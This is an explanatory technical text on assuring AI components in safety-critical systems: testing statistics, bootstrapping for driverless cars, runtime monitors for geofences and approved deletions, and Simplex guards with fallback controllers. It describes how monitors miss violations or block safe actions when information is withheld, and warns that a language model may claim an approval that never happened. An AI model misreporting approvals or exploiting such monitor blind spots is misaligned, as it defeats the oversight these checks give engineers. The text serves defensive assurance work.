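A component that has run without failure has a 50% chance of surviving for the same length of time again. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of surviving another 10,000 is only 1 in 11. To have even a 50% chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, it must first run for 10⁹ hours without failing, which would take a single copy about 114,000 years of continuous operation. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would still take about 114 years, and a 90% chance would require a test nine times as long.

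No argument over the flat prior will close a gap of several orders of magnitude, although Littlewood and Strigini, who reach the same formula, accept that people can argue about how to represent ignorance. Other statistical methods give similar results. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, it would take about 114 years on average to see one failure, and they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

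Repairing faults as testing reveals them doesn't help enough either, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend for a small experimental program. To reach the aviation target, its developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

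Simulation can run faster than real time, and Butler and Finelli show that this could make testing feasible for some slow systems. Testing a system that handles one input a day would take 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Testing a flight control system, which handles about ten inputs a second, would take more than a million years.

Developers of driverless cars use simulation heavily. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Waymo had by then simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven 20 million on real roads. But simulated miles count as evidence about real roads only if the simulator produces dangerous situations as often as real roads do, including situations its designers did not anticipate.

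### What understanding adds

Regulators approve aircraft software without 114,000 years of testing. Western civil aviation regulators ask for evidence of good engineering practice to address design faults in software and don't require a statistical demonstration, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). Bloomfield and Rushby explain why such evidence can justify a claim about failure rates. Engineers examine the design and become confident that it contains no faults that matter for safety, and a component without such faults won't cause a harmful failure however long it runs.

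Let p be the probability, before testing, that the component has no such faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how to combine p with a test in which nothing failed. In terms of hours, the probability of surviving another m hours after passing a test of n hours is at least the minimum, over all failure rates r, of

[p + (1 − p) e^(−r(n + m))] / [p + (1 − p) e^(−rn)].

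The denominator is the probability of passing the test, which a component can do either by having no faults or by having faults that happen not to cause a failure during the test. The numerator is the probability of passing the test and then surviving another m hours. Nobody knows how often a faulty component would fail, so the method assumes whichever failure rate gives the lowest ratio, which is why it is called conservative Bayesian inference. The worst rate is neither very high nor very low, because the test would almost certainly have revealed a very high rate, while a very low rate would do little harm later.

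Take p = 0.95 and m = 10n, so that the engineers want to predict ten times as many hours as they have tested. The minimum is at r ≈ 0.24/n, which means that a faulty component would fail about once in every 4n hours. It would have a 78% chance of passing the test but only a 9% chance of surviving the next 10n hours. The bound is then

(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.069) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.784) ≈ 0.96.

With the flat prior, the same test gave a probability of only 0.09. The lower bound changes with p as follows:

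| Probability of no faults before testing (p) | Surviving another n hours | Surviving another 10n hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 0.96 comes from p itself. A component that is free of faults with probability 0.95 will survive any period with at least that probability, even without testing. Strigini and Povyakalo expect that users and regulators would still want evidence about the remaining 5% chance that the component has faults, in case those faults would make it fail often. A feasible test can provide that evidence.

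It is hard to justify a value as high as 0.95, even for conventional software. One possible source of evidence is the development method's record. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that if all k of a method's earlier products succeeded and nothing else is known about the method, the next product will succeed with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2). Reaching 0.95 takes 18 successes in a row, and nobody can be certain that the earlier products had no faults. In 2014, Rushby was still proposing experiments, in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, to test the theory that following standards justifies confidence in the absence of faults, which in turn supports a prediction of failure-free operation. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that thorough assessments made before operation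 can be wrong.

The problem is worse for an opaque AI component, because nobody understands it well enough to justify any substantial value of p. For driverless cars, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes "safe enough" rather than perfection as the goal, and assumes that the failure rate is above zero because software failures have already contributed to deaths. That assumption makes p zero, as in the last row of the table, where a clean test supports no claim unless the engineers can justify some other belief about the failure rate.

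The assessors might instead claim to be confident, before testing, that the component is much better than its target. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much this would shorten testing for a driverless car that has to match the average US driver, at about one death per 100 million miles. Without prior knowledge, the car must drive 275 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that it meets the target. If the assessors start out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than the target, 69 million miles are enough. But they would need a good reason for that 90%, and such a reason is as hard to find for an opaque network as a reason for a high p.

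### Learning from early operation

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers don't need confidence in all 10⁹ hours when a system first enters service. In the first year there may be only a few copies, running for perhaps 10⁵ hours in total. If p is high, the calculation above lets engineers predict about ten times as many hours as they have observed, so 10⁴ hours of testing are enough for the first year. If that year passes without a failure, its 10⁵ hours support the next 10⁶, and so on, in a process called bootstrapping.

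Bishop and colleagues (2022) propose a rule for deciding how fast a fleet may grow. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation before the chance of a mishap reaches an agreed limit. Safe operation extends the horizon, but a larger fleet reaches it sooner. Running day and night, 100 vehicles would take more than a year to reach a horizon of a million hours, while 1,000 vehicles would reach it in about six weeks.

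Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, objects to this kind of argument. In the abstract of his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argues that bootstrapping on test miles alone exposes road users to undue risk, as do "probably perfect" arguments, which start from a high probability that the system has no faults. In the outline of his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that "safety testing" with no driver in the car is itself unsafe and that bootstrapping won't fix this. He prefers to bootstrap on the safety case rather than on vehicle testing. Bloomfield and Rushby, citing other work of his, report that he accepts bootstrapping when it rests on justified prior confidence, but he is more critical of it in the talk.

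They agree with Koopman that early users face a higher estimated risk per hour because there is less evidence at that stage, but argue that this is ethically sound as long as the initial risk is tolerable and operators use the experience they gain to reduce that risk further.

This reply is more convincing for a passenger who chooses to board a new type of aircraft than for a pedestrian who never agreed to share the road with a driverless car. The reply also depends on p. Without p, engineers have to use the flat prior, where n hours without failure give 90% confidence for only another n/9 hours. A year without failure would then support about six more weeks of operation with a fleet of the same size.

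Waymo's cars reached one million miles with nobody at the wheel in early 2023. Later that year, Koopman (2023) listed a boast of five million miles of testing among the industry's overstated claims, because proving that the cars save lives takes more than 100 million miles. Fleets have grown a great deal since, and a large operator can eventually drive hundreds of millions of miles, but by then the public has already been exposed to the risk that the evidence was supposed to rule out.

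Companies can make a claim about severe crashes sooner than one about deaths, because severe crashes are more common. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes reducing total harm as only a starting point. His *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds requirements such as not driving negligently and not shifting risk unfairly from some people to others.

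The cars and their surroundings also change during testing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that carry evidence over from an old software version to a new one by assuming that the new version is better. This assumption needs its own evidence, because retraining a network to fix one fault may change its behaviour in unrelated situations.

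Moving a car to a new area raises a similar problem. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), assessors start 80% confident that the car is safe enough, and it then handles 200 scenarios in the new area without a failure. This alone raises their confidence to 84%. If the car has also handled 1,000 scenarios in the old area, their confidence rises to about 90%, but then levels off however many more scenarios from the old area they add. Even this gain assumes a favourable move, since adverse scenarios make up 9% of the total in the new area and 14% in the old one.

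### Do benchmarks and red-team exercises count?

Developers of general-purpose AI models rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and on red-team exercises, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Both kinds of test are useful, but to support a claim about failure rates, a test has to meet strict conditions, which Bloomfield and Rushby set out.

To estimate how often a system will fail in use, testers must draw test cases at random from the operational profile, which describes the situations the system will meet and how often each will occur. Benchmark designers usually choose tasks because they are difficult or easy to score, so a model that fails 5% of them might fail much more or much less often in use. Red-teamers deliberately depart from the profile to look for the inputs most likely to cause trouble. Any failure they find refutes the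 claim that the model never fails in that way, but if they find none, they can't use that result to estimate a failure rate.

The test oracle, which decides whether each result is a success or a failure, must also be correct. This is fairly easy for a mathematics problem with one numerical answer. For advice to a patient, the oracle is a person or another AI model, and its mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a model gives harmful advice once in a million conversations, and the oracle wrongly objects to one harmless conversation in a thousand. Someone will have to check about a thousand false alarms for each real failure. An oracle that cannot recognise some kind of harm will miss every case of it, and a longer test won't reveal this.

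Finally, test results predict a model's behavior only if future conditions resemble those of the test. Developers update their models, users find new uses for them, and attackers look for new weaknesses, so last year's results may not apply today. Questions from published benchmarks can also end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do better on them than on new questions.

Most benchmarks would be too small even if they met all these conditions. A perfect score on 500 randomly chosen tasks shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would require about three million tasks without a failure.

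Developers could come closer to a valid test by randomly sampling records of real use and having experts judge them. The samples would reflect the operational profile, at least for the current version and its current users, but the experts could still misjudge them. Bloomfield and Rushby classify red-teaming as a weak form of assurance, and in 2024 they found that the company and national safety frameworks they examined considered only weak forms. They add that everyday assurance methods don't scale to the levels of confidence that critical systems need.

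### Where testing is enough

Testing works much better for less strict targets. About 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure give 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Bloomfield and Rushby associate 10⁻³ with weak assurance, 10⁻⁶ with modest assurance and 10⁻⁹ with strong assurance. They warn that making the tests statistically valid is hard even at 10⁻³.

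The British nuclear regulator accepts this kind of evidence. It asks for a safety argument with two parts, one about the quality of the engineering and the other an independent check that includes statistical testing. According to Bishop and colleagues, this is practical because each system is one of several different layers of protection, so no single layer has to meet an extreme target. These systems also rarely have to act. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a protection system that is expected to face 100 demands in its lifetime. If its engineers are 90% confident that it has no faults and it passes 1,000 tests, it has more than a 95% chance of handling all 100 demands correctly.

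A modest dependability target may also be enough where the alternative is poor. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce overall risk, since human surgeons make mistakes and cannot act at all in some situations.

An AI component can have a modest target if something else prevents its mistakes from causing harm. For the aircraft with learned steering, engineers might require that the network issue a command that would take the aircraft out of the permitted volume no more than once in 1,000 hours. They could support this with 3,000 hours of representative flying without such a command, or about four months for one aircraft in continuous flight. A distance check that takes over near the boundary would have to provide the rest of the protection. Engineers could justify a high value of p for that check, but they could not simply multiply the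 two failure rates, because the situations in which the network fails might also be the hardest ones for the check.

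## What does runtime verification check, and what can it not check?

The distance check on the aircraft answers a smaller question than a proof about its steering would. Both questions concern traces. A trace is the recorded sequence of states or events in one run of a system, such as the position fixes from one flight. Let T be the set of all traces that a system can produce within the stated assumptions, and let L(φ) be the set of all traces that have some required property φ. Verification at design time asks whether

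T ⊆ L(φ),

which means that every possible trace has the property. Runtime verification asks whether

u ∈ L(φ),

where u is the trace of the run now in progress.

If the aircraft takes one fix a second and its navigation unit distinguishes 100 distances from the wall, an hour's flight has 100³⁶⁰⁰ conceivable traces. A proof must cover every one that the aircraft could fly, while a program that checks the current flight reads only 3,600 numbers. Leucker and Schallhart's *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (2008) makes the same comparison in terms of computing time. For a standard kind of abstract machine, checking a single trace is much easier than checking that one set of traces contains another, which is PSPACE-complete, so every known method for it can take exponentially long.

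### Why the component can stay a black box

The set T depends on how the component works, so proving something about T requires knowing the component's interior or having a faithful model of it. The trace u comes from observation alone, so if a short rule and a network with a billion weights steer the aircraft along the same path, the check gives the same result for both.

Leucker and Schallhart recommend runtime verification for library code that comes without source code, and for environments that nobody can describe precisely enough to test against. Both conditions apply to an opaque AI component in city traffic.

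The engineers still have to write φ in terms of quantities the system can observe. For the geofence, this is much less work than specifying the steering, because φ concerns only the distance and does not specify which way to turn.

However, a runtime verification result covers only one trace. If engineers find at design time that a finite system can return to exactly the same state, they know it could repeat that loop for ever. They cannot conclude this from seeing the same readings twice in operation, because the readings leave out most of the system's state. Sánchez and Schneider (2019) describe runtime verification as giving up completeness to gain applicability, since nobody observes all the traces and usually only the beginning of one is available.

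Leucker and Schallhart point out that checks built into the finished system amount to "testing forever" and are complete in that sense. While the checks are running, engineers don't have to predict the system's later behavior from tests done before use.

Checking also takes memory and processor time. If the check shares a processor with the system, it may change the timing of the behaviour it checks, so the system may have different properties with the check than without it. Leucker and Schallhart see separate hardware as the only simple way to avoid this problem.

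### Three verdicts

A monitor is a component that reads a trace and reports a verdict on whether a property holds. It can work offline, on recordings, or online, while the system runs. An online monitor's trace is always unfinished, so a plain yes or no is misleading. For example, if the aircraft has stayed inside its fence for ten minutes, "yes" would wrongly suggest that it can no longer leave.

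Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore define three verdicts on a property φ after a finite trace u:

- **Satisfied:** every possible continuation of u has the property.
- **Violated:** no possible continuation has it.
- **Inconclusive:** some continuations have it and others don't.

One example is a program that must not start a parallel thread before it has finished initialising. The monitor has three states, one for each verdict. It starts in the inconclusive state and stays there until one of these events occurs. If a thread starts first, it moves to the violated state, and if initialisation finishes first, it moves to the satisfied state. It never leaves either of these, because no later event can change the verdict. A monitor that follows the definition gives a verdict as soon as the trace justifies one, and never earlier.

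Bauer and colleagues show how to generate such monitors automatically from formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for properties of sequences with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In the worst case, the size of the monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. But almost all the monitors they generated from a published collection of common specification patterns had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

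### Deletions that need approval

Suppose an AI component manages files and may delete an object only after somebody has approved the deletion of that object. The formula looks backwards in time:

for every object x: always ( delete(x) → once approve(x) ).

"Once" means at this step or at some earlier one. Because the past is already in the trace, the monitor can judge every deletion immediately. It doesn't need to keep the whole trace, only a set A of the objects with an approval, which is empty at the start. It updates A as follows:

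1. On approve(x), add x to A.
2. On delete(x), look for x in A. If x is there, the deletion is allowed. If it isn't, report a violation.
3. On any other event, do nothing.

Here is a short run:

| Event | Set A afterwards | This event | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve(report) | {report} | allowed | inconclusive |
| delete(report) | {report} | allowed | inconclusive |
| approve(photo) | {report, photo} | allowed | inconclusive |
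| delete(invoice) | {report, photo} | not allowed | violated |
| delete(photo) | {report, photo} | allowed | violated |

The verdict on the whole trace never becomes "satisfied", because an unapproved deletion could always come next. Once the invoice is deleted without approval, the verdict stays "violated", even though the deletion of the photo is legitimate. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) points out that a system that blocks actions whenever the whole-trace verdict is "violated" would refuse every later request, including safe ones. To decide about a single request, engineers need a verdict on that request given what came before it, though an auditor may still want the verdict on the whole trace.

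Writing the formula also shows that the files' owners must decide whether an approval can be used more than once, which is easy to miss in the English sentence. If somebody restores the report from a backup, the monitor will allow a second deletion under the old approval. If each approval should count only once, the monitor must remove x from A after x is deleted.

The monitor also has to distinguish between objects. Leucker and Schallhart give the example of a rule that programs must close every file they open. If the formula didn't identify each file, the monitor would count closing one file as closing another.

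Ferrando tested the effect of losing this information. In his experiment, a scripted workflow was allowed to send a report about an incident only after an approval for that incident. It made eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe. With full information, his monitors blocked all six and let both safe reports through. When he removed the incident's identity from what the approval monitor received, one unsafe report got through because an approval for one incident now counted for another. When he withheld the approval events instead, the monitor blocked both safe reports. The experiment shows that missing information can make a monitor allow unsafe actions or block safe ones, but eight constructed requests can't give an error rate.

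### Distance to the boundary

For measured quantities, a monitor can give a margin as well as a verdict. Signal temporal logic is a form of temporal logic for quantities that vary over time. Its "robustness" is the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates a property, and has nothing to do with a neural network's robustness to altered images. For the property that the distance d to the wall never reaches zero,

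always ( d > 0 ),

the robustness ρ is the smallest distance so far. The monitor stores this one number and replaces it whenever a new fix is smaller.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (metres) | 110 | 90 | 68 | 45 | 24 | 31 | 40 |
| Robustness ρ (metres) | 110 | 90 | 68 | 45 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The final value means that the aircraft would still have been inside the fence at each fix even if every measured distance to the fence had been too high by any amount less than 24 metres. No fix is wrong by more than 5 metres, so the true distance at each fix was at least 19 metres.

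The aircraft also moves between fixes, at no more than 25 metres per second over the ground. Between the fixes at 24 and 31 metres, it could at worst have flown towards the wall for 0.36 seconds, reaching 15 metres, and then flown straight back. After subtracting the navigation error, the engineers can conclude that the true distance was never below 10 metres. If the result had been negative, they could not have ruled out a breach between two fixes, even though every fix was inside the fence.

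As the flight continues, ρ can fall but never rise. The verdict is therefore inconclusive while ρ is positive, and the violation is permanent once ρ reaches zero.

The operator "eventually within two seconds" takes the largest value in the window instead of the smallest. For example, if the distance must exceed 35 metres at some point between seconds 4 and 6, the robustness is max(24, 31, 40) − 35 = 5 metres.

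### Properties on which no verdict ever comes

The rules about deletions and distances are both safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. If a trace violates a safety property, some finite beginning of the trace is enough to prove it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the aircraft lands. A monitor can report that this property is satisfied once the aircraft has landed, but it can never report a violation, because the aircraft might still land later.

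For some properties the monitor can't give either verdict. Leucker and Schallhart's example is that every request eventually gets an answer:

always ( request → eventually answer ).

A monitor can never reach a definite verdict on the property that every request is eventually answered. After any finite trace, the property could still hold, because all outstanding requests might be answered and no new ones arrive, so the monitor can't report a violation. It also can't report that the property is satisfied, because a new request might arrive and never be answered. A property is monitorable after a given trace if some continuation could still lead to a definite verdict, so this property is not monitorable after any trace.

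Leucker and Schallhart describe a refinement in which the monitor reports "presumably false" while a request is waiting and "presumably true" when none is. These verdicts may help an operator, but "presumably false" is not evidence of a violation, and the monitor can switch between the two indefinitely.

Researchers give apparently conflicting accounts of which properties can be monitored. In *Runtime Certification* (2008), Rushby writes that monitoring can ensure only safety properties. Bauer and colleagues call it a misleading popular belief that monitoring suits only safety properties, and show that the monitorable class is larger. One of their examples requires that either p holds forever, or r eventually happens and p or q holds at every step until then. This property is monitorable because, while the verdict is undecided, the next event could always settle it. But if only q holds forever,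 the property is violated and the monitor never reports it. Rushby's narrower class is the relevant one for assurance, because engineers need the monitor to detect every violation.

A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. Rushby illustrates this with an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge was giving the fuel pumps correct commands, but a fault kept it from putting them on the data bus. A rule that the pumps must run at least once an hour could have produced an alarm, whereas a rule that they must eventually run never would have. Rushby adds that checking the computer against its own low-level requirements would not have revealed the problem, because those requirements were faulty.

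### Facts that are not in the trace

A monitor can give correct verdicts only about facts that its input reveals, and Ferrando states this condition exactly. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives from a trace τ, and let b(τ) be the correct verdict. A monitor that is always right can exist if and only if, for all traces τ and τ′ that can occur,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

If two situations look the same to the monitor but call for different verdicts, no improvement to its program will help.

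A Boeing 777 ran into such a problem near Perth, Australia, in August 2005. The unit that supplied the autopilot with air and motion data restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty. Its software assumed that at most one would be faulty, and the autopilot reacted wildly to essentially random inputs. Rushby thinks a monitor could not have checked this assumption directly, because it isn't always feasible to detect a faulty component.

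A language model's own account of what happened can't reliably fill gaps in the trace. For example, Ferrando warns that a model's statement that somebody approved an action is not evidence that they did. That evidence has to come from a source the model can't write to.

#### Harm that appears years later

Suppose an AI component recommends doses of a medicine, and some doses cause damage that appears only after eight years. "No patient suffers damage within ten years of treatment" is a safety property, and a monitor with access to medical records could check it. But the monitor would raise its first alarm eight years after the first harmful dose. By then the component might have recommended the same dose to thousands of people, and the alarm would help protect only patients treated later.

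#### Equal treatment

Some requirements compare several runs. Suppose a lender must give the same decision to any two applicants who differ only in race. For all runs r and s,

if r and s differ only in race, then decision(r) = decision(s).

No single application can violate a rule that matching applicants must receive the same decision. A monitor that keeps records could report a violation if it found two matching applicants with different decisions, but real applicants rarely match so closely.

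The lender could instead submit each application twice, changing the race in the copy, and compare the results. Each application then provides both runs needed for the comparison, so it can be checked on its own. This method doubles the computation and works only if the second run has no effects in the world. It also misses a component that uses postcode as a substitute for race, because the copy has the same postcode as the original.

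Automated fact-checking has a similar gap. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for that field, that systems generally keep no record of whether they would have judged a claim the same way if it had been worded differently. A monitor could submit a reworded version, but then something has to determine whether the two versions make the same claim.

#### Requirements that nobody can write down

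A monitor can only check a property that is written in a form a machine can evaluate. Rueß and Burton regard human intuition and ethical judgement as impossible to specify, yet they observe that engineers increasingly hand over decisions that used to rest on them to AI components. Even established tasks can lack a definition of success. Kekatos and colleagues found that automated fact-checkers routinely match new claims with old ones and write justifications for their verdicts, but that neither task has a stated criterion for a correct result.

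Developers might ask a language model to translate a requirement from English into a formula. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into a formal planning language kept their meaning. The review cautions that most of the main findings in its field, each based on one or two studies, could change substantially with further research. Even if wrong formulas are rare, they are dangerous because the monitor will check the wrong property and give no sign of the mistake.

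Another response is to check whether an input looks familiar. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) do this in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* because learned components have no clear behavioural specification. They record the ranges of values inside a network when it classifies images correctly, and separately when it makes mistakes. If a new image produces values that fall only within the "correct" ranges, the monitor accepts the network's answer. If the values fall within both kinds of range, the monitor returns "uncertain", and otherwise it rejects the answer. This method requires access to the network's internal values but no understanding of what they mean. The monitor can still accept a wrong answer, because a network can misclassify an image that resembles ones it classified correctly.

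### Checking a stricter property instead

Engineers can often deal with a requirement R that they can't check by checking a stricter property C that they can. This is a conservative simplification if

L(C) ⊆ L(R),

so that every trace that satisfies C also satisfies R. A monitor for C then misses no violation of R. The price is false alarms, which come from traces that satisfy R but not C.

The geofence needs a simplification of this kind because the monitor can't observe the true distance to the wall. If it raised an alarm only when the measured distance reached zero, the aircraft could already be 5 metres outside. With an alarm at a measured distance of 5 metres, the monitor reports every fix at which the aircraft is at or beyond the wall, but it may also raise a false alarm when the true distance is as much as 10 metres.

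The same method can remove an undefined concept from a rule. A car must not hit pedestrians, but nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. A stricter rule that doesn't mention pedestrians is that the car must always be able to stop before it reaches any solid object, though this also makes it brake for cardboard boxes. When information is missing, a monitor can treat the unknown as forbidden. Ferrando's monitor did this when it blocked two safe reports because approval events were missing.

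Some substitutes that look similar are not conservative. The files' owners presumably want the component never to delete any file that somebody still needs. The approval rule is a substitute for that requirement, but a person can approve the deletion of the wrong file, so a trace can satisfy the rule and still violate the requirement. The rule is conservative only if approvers never make this mistake, and an assurance case would need evidence that they don't.

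A strict enough rule nearly always exists. For example, a rule against taking off would keep an aircraft inside its fence. But a rule's usefulness depends on how much trouble its false alarms cause. Suppose the aircraft would escape on one flight in 10,000, and the simplified check raises an alarm on one flight in 100. About 99 out of every 100 alarms would be false. The owner may accept this if an alarm only cuts short a crop survey, but people who have to respond to each alarm may start to ignore them.

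False alarms can also be dangerous. On an American Airlines Airbus A300 in May 1997, the display system's software classed a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and triggered a reset. According to Rushby, the reading was real. The reset blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover from a major upset.

### Detecting a violation and predicting one

Even a perfect monitor for "the distance never reaches zero" reports a violation only when the aircraft reaches the wall, too late for it to turn away.

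The three-valued definition doesn't solve this, although it requires the earliest possible verdict. At second 4 in the table, the aircraft is 24 metres from the wall and has just covered 21 metres in one second. The verdict is still inconclusive, as it was at 110 metres, because the definition counts every continuation that can be written down, including one in which the next fix is 500 metres from the wall. To predict a breach, the monitor has to exclude physically impossible continuations, which requires limits on the aircraft's speed, the wind and the response time.

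The proof for the conventional autopilot used the same limits to show that 60 metres leaves enough room to turn back from a single straight wall. A monitor for

always ( d > 60 )

therefore raises the alarm while there is still time. In the table it does so at second 3, when the distance is 45 metres. This is another conservative simplification. The figures could come from a flight on which the learned steering turned back unaided, and the alarm would then have been unnecessary.

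A monitor with more information could raise fewer false alarms. An aircraft that flies parallel to the wall at 50 metres breaks the 60-metre rule without getting any closer. A monitor that also used the aircraft's heading could avoid this alarm, but it would have to allow for how far the aircraft might turn towards the wall before anything could stop it. Since nobody can predict what an opaque steering network will do next, that allowance has to be based on the aircraft's physical limits.

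Prediction therefore depends on assumptions about the world in a way that detection does not. If the wind exceeds its assumed limit, the alarm may come too late. Rushby recommends stating such assumptions explicitly, in the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R,

which means that the design S meets the requirement R provided that all the assumptions A hold. Engineers can then monitor those assumptions that the system is able to observe. An aircraft that measures the wind can report that the limit no longer holds long before it comes near the wall. This doesn't mean that an accident is imminent, since a strong wind does no harm a kilometre from the boundary. Rushby suggests responses ranging from a note in a log to immediate recovery.

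Deletions are easier in this respect, because the component has to request one before it can happen. If every request goes through the monitor, and the system holds it until the monitor gives a verdict, the monitor needs no model of the world to give that verdict in time. If the monitor receives only a log of completed deletions, it can still identify an unapproved one, but only after the file is gone.

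## How does a guard keep the system safe when a check fails?

A monitor only reports, so keeping the aircraft inside its fence requires a guard, which is a monitor that can also block, correct or replace the behaviour it checks. The simplest guard switches control from the steering network to a conventional controller, called the fallback, when the aircraft gets too close to the fence. The fallback then brings the aircraft to a stop.

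Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. It was originally meant to let engineers try out new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the broader term "run time assurance" for any mechanism that filters the commands of an unverified controller, whether an AI component or a human pilot.

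### One cycle of the guard

Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The AI controller reads its sensors and proposes a command. The safety argument doesn't assume that the command is sensible.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position and speed from instruments whose accuracy engineers have established. It calculates whether the fallback could still keep the aircraft inside the fence if it had to take over after this command.
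3. If it could, the decision logic passes the command to the motors. If it couldn't, or if the command arrives late or not at all, the decision logic connects the fallback instead.
4. The fallback flies a simple manoeuvre until some release condition holds, and the decision logic may then reconnect the AI controller.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard uses no AI for perception or action and has been assured by conventional means. Their example is the geofenced aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, such a guard doesn't become harder to verify as the controller it protects against grows more complex.

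The design combines two older aviation patterns, which *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines for use with AI. In the first, a monitor disconnects a faulty function without replacing it, which is acceptable only if the aircraft can do without that function. In the second, a backup takes over, but the main function has to detect its own failure, which is hard for a neural network. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, to level E. Fenn and colleagues suggest that a learned function could be built to level C if the monitor or backup that protects against its failures meets level A.

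The guard also has to keep working when the AI component's computer crashes or an attacker takes it over. Nesti and colleagues run the guard and the AI component on one chip, but a small supervisory program keeps them in separate compartments. The neural network runs under Linux in one compartment. The other contains the monitor and the fallback, and it also handles the sensors and motors, so the network cannot move anything except through the guard. *GURU* notes that identical copies share the same software faults, so the fallback shouldn't be a second copy of the main software.

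### States from which the fallback can still recover

Checking whether the aircraft is still inside the fence is not enough, because by then it may be too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but nothing can prevent the collision.

To make this precise, let A be the set of allowed states, where a state includes speed as well as position. Let φ(t, x) be the state that the system reaches t seconds after the fallback takes over in state x. The set of recoverable states is

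R = { x : φ(t, x) is in A for all t ≥ 0 }.

Every recoverable state is allowed, but some allowed states, like the speeding car's, are not recoverable. Once the system is in a state that is not recoverable, the fallback will eventually break the requirement, even if it works perfectly. The system therefore has to switch to the fallback while its state is still recoverable. Which states are recoverable depends on the fallback, so a car with better brakes has more of them.

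The safety argument has three steps:

1. The aircraft starts in R.
2. The guard leaves the network in control for the next short period only if the aircraft is certain to remain in R throughout that period.
3. Otherwise the fallback takes over. It keeps the aircraft in R, because if its whole future path is allowed now, the rest of that path will still be allowed later.

The aircraft is therefore always in R, and so always inside the fence. None of these steps depends on how the network works.

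Engineers can sometimes calculate R before the system enters service. For complex vehicles, the calculation may be intractable or may give a set much smaller than the true one. Engineers can instead simulate the fallback's manoeuvre from the present state during operation. A simulation cannot cover an infinite future, so it runs until the simulated vehicle reaches a condition in which it can stay safe indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a standstill for ground vehicles, a circling pattern for fixed-wing aircraft and a safe orbit for spacecraft. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but its predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

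### Sixty-five metres from the fence

Suppose the learned steering now flies a multicopter, which can brake to a hover. The earlier aircraft could only turn back, so its 60-metre rule doesn't apply. The multicopter flies at up to 20 metres per second over the ground, and the fallback brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Braking begins up to half a second after a position fix. In the worst case, the aircraft is flying straight at the fence at full speed.

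1. **Delay.** In half a second the aircraft covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres.
2. **Braking.** Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/(2a), which is 400/8 = 50 metres.
3. **Total.** The aircraft needs 60 metres of true distance.
4. **Position error.** The measured distance may be 5 metres too long, so the guard has to switch at a measured distance of 65 metres.

In general, for a position error e and a delay t, the switching margin d must satisfy

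d ≥ e + v × t + v²/(2a).

If the engineers chose 50 metres instead, the aircraft might actually be 45 metres from the fence when the system switched to the fallback. It would have 35 metres left when it began braking, and would cross the fence at about 11 metres per second even though the fallback worked as designed.

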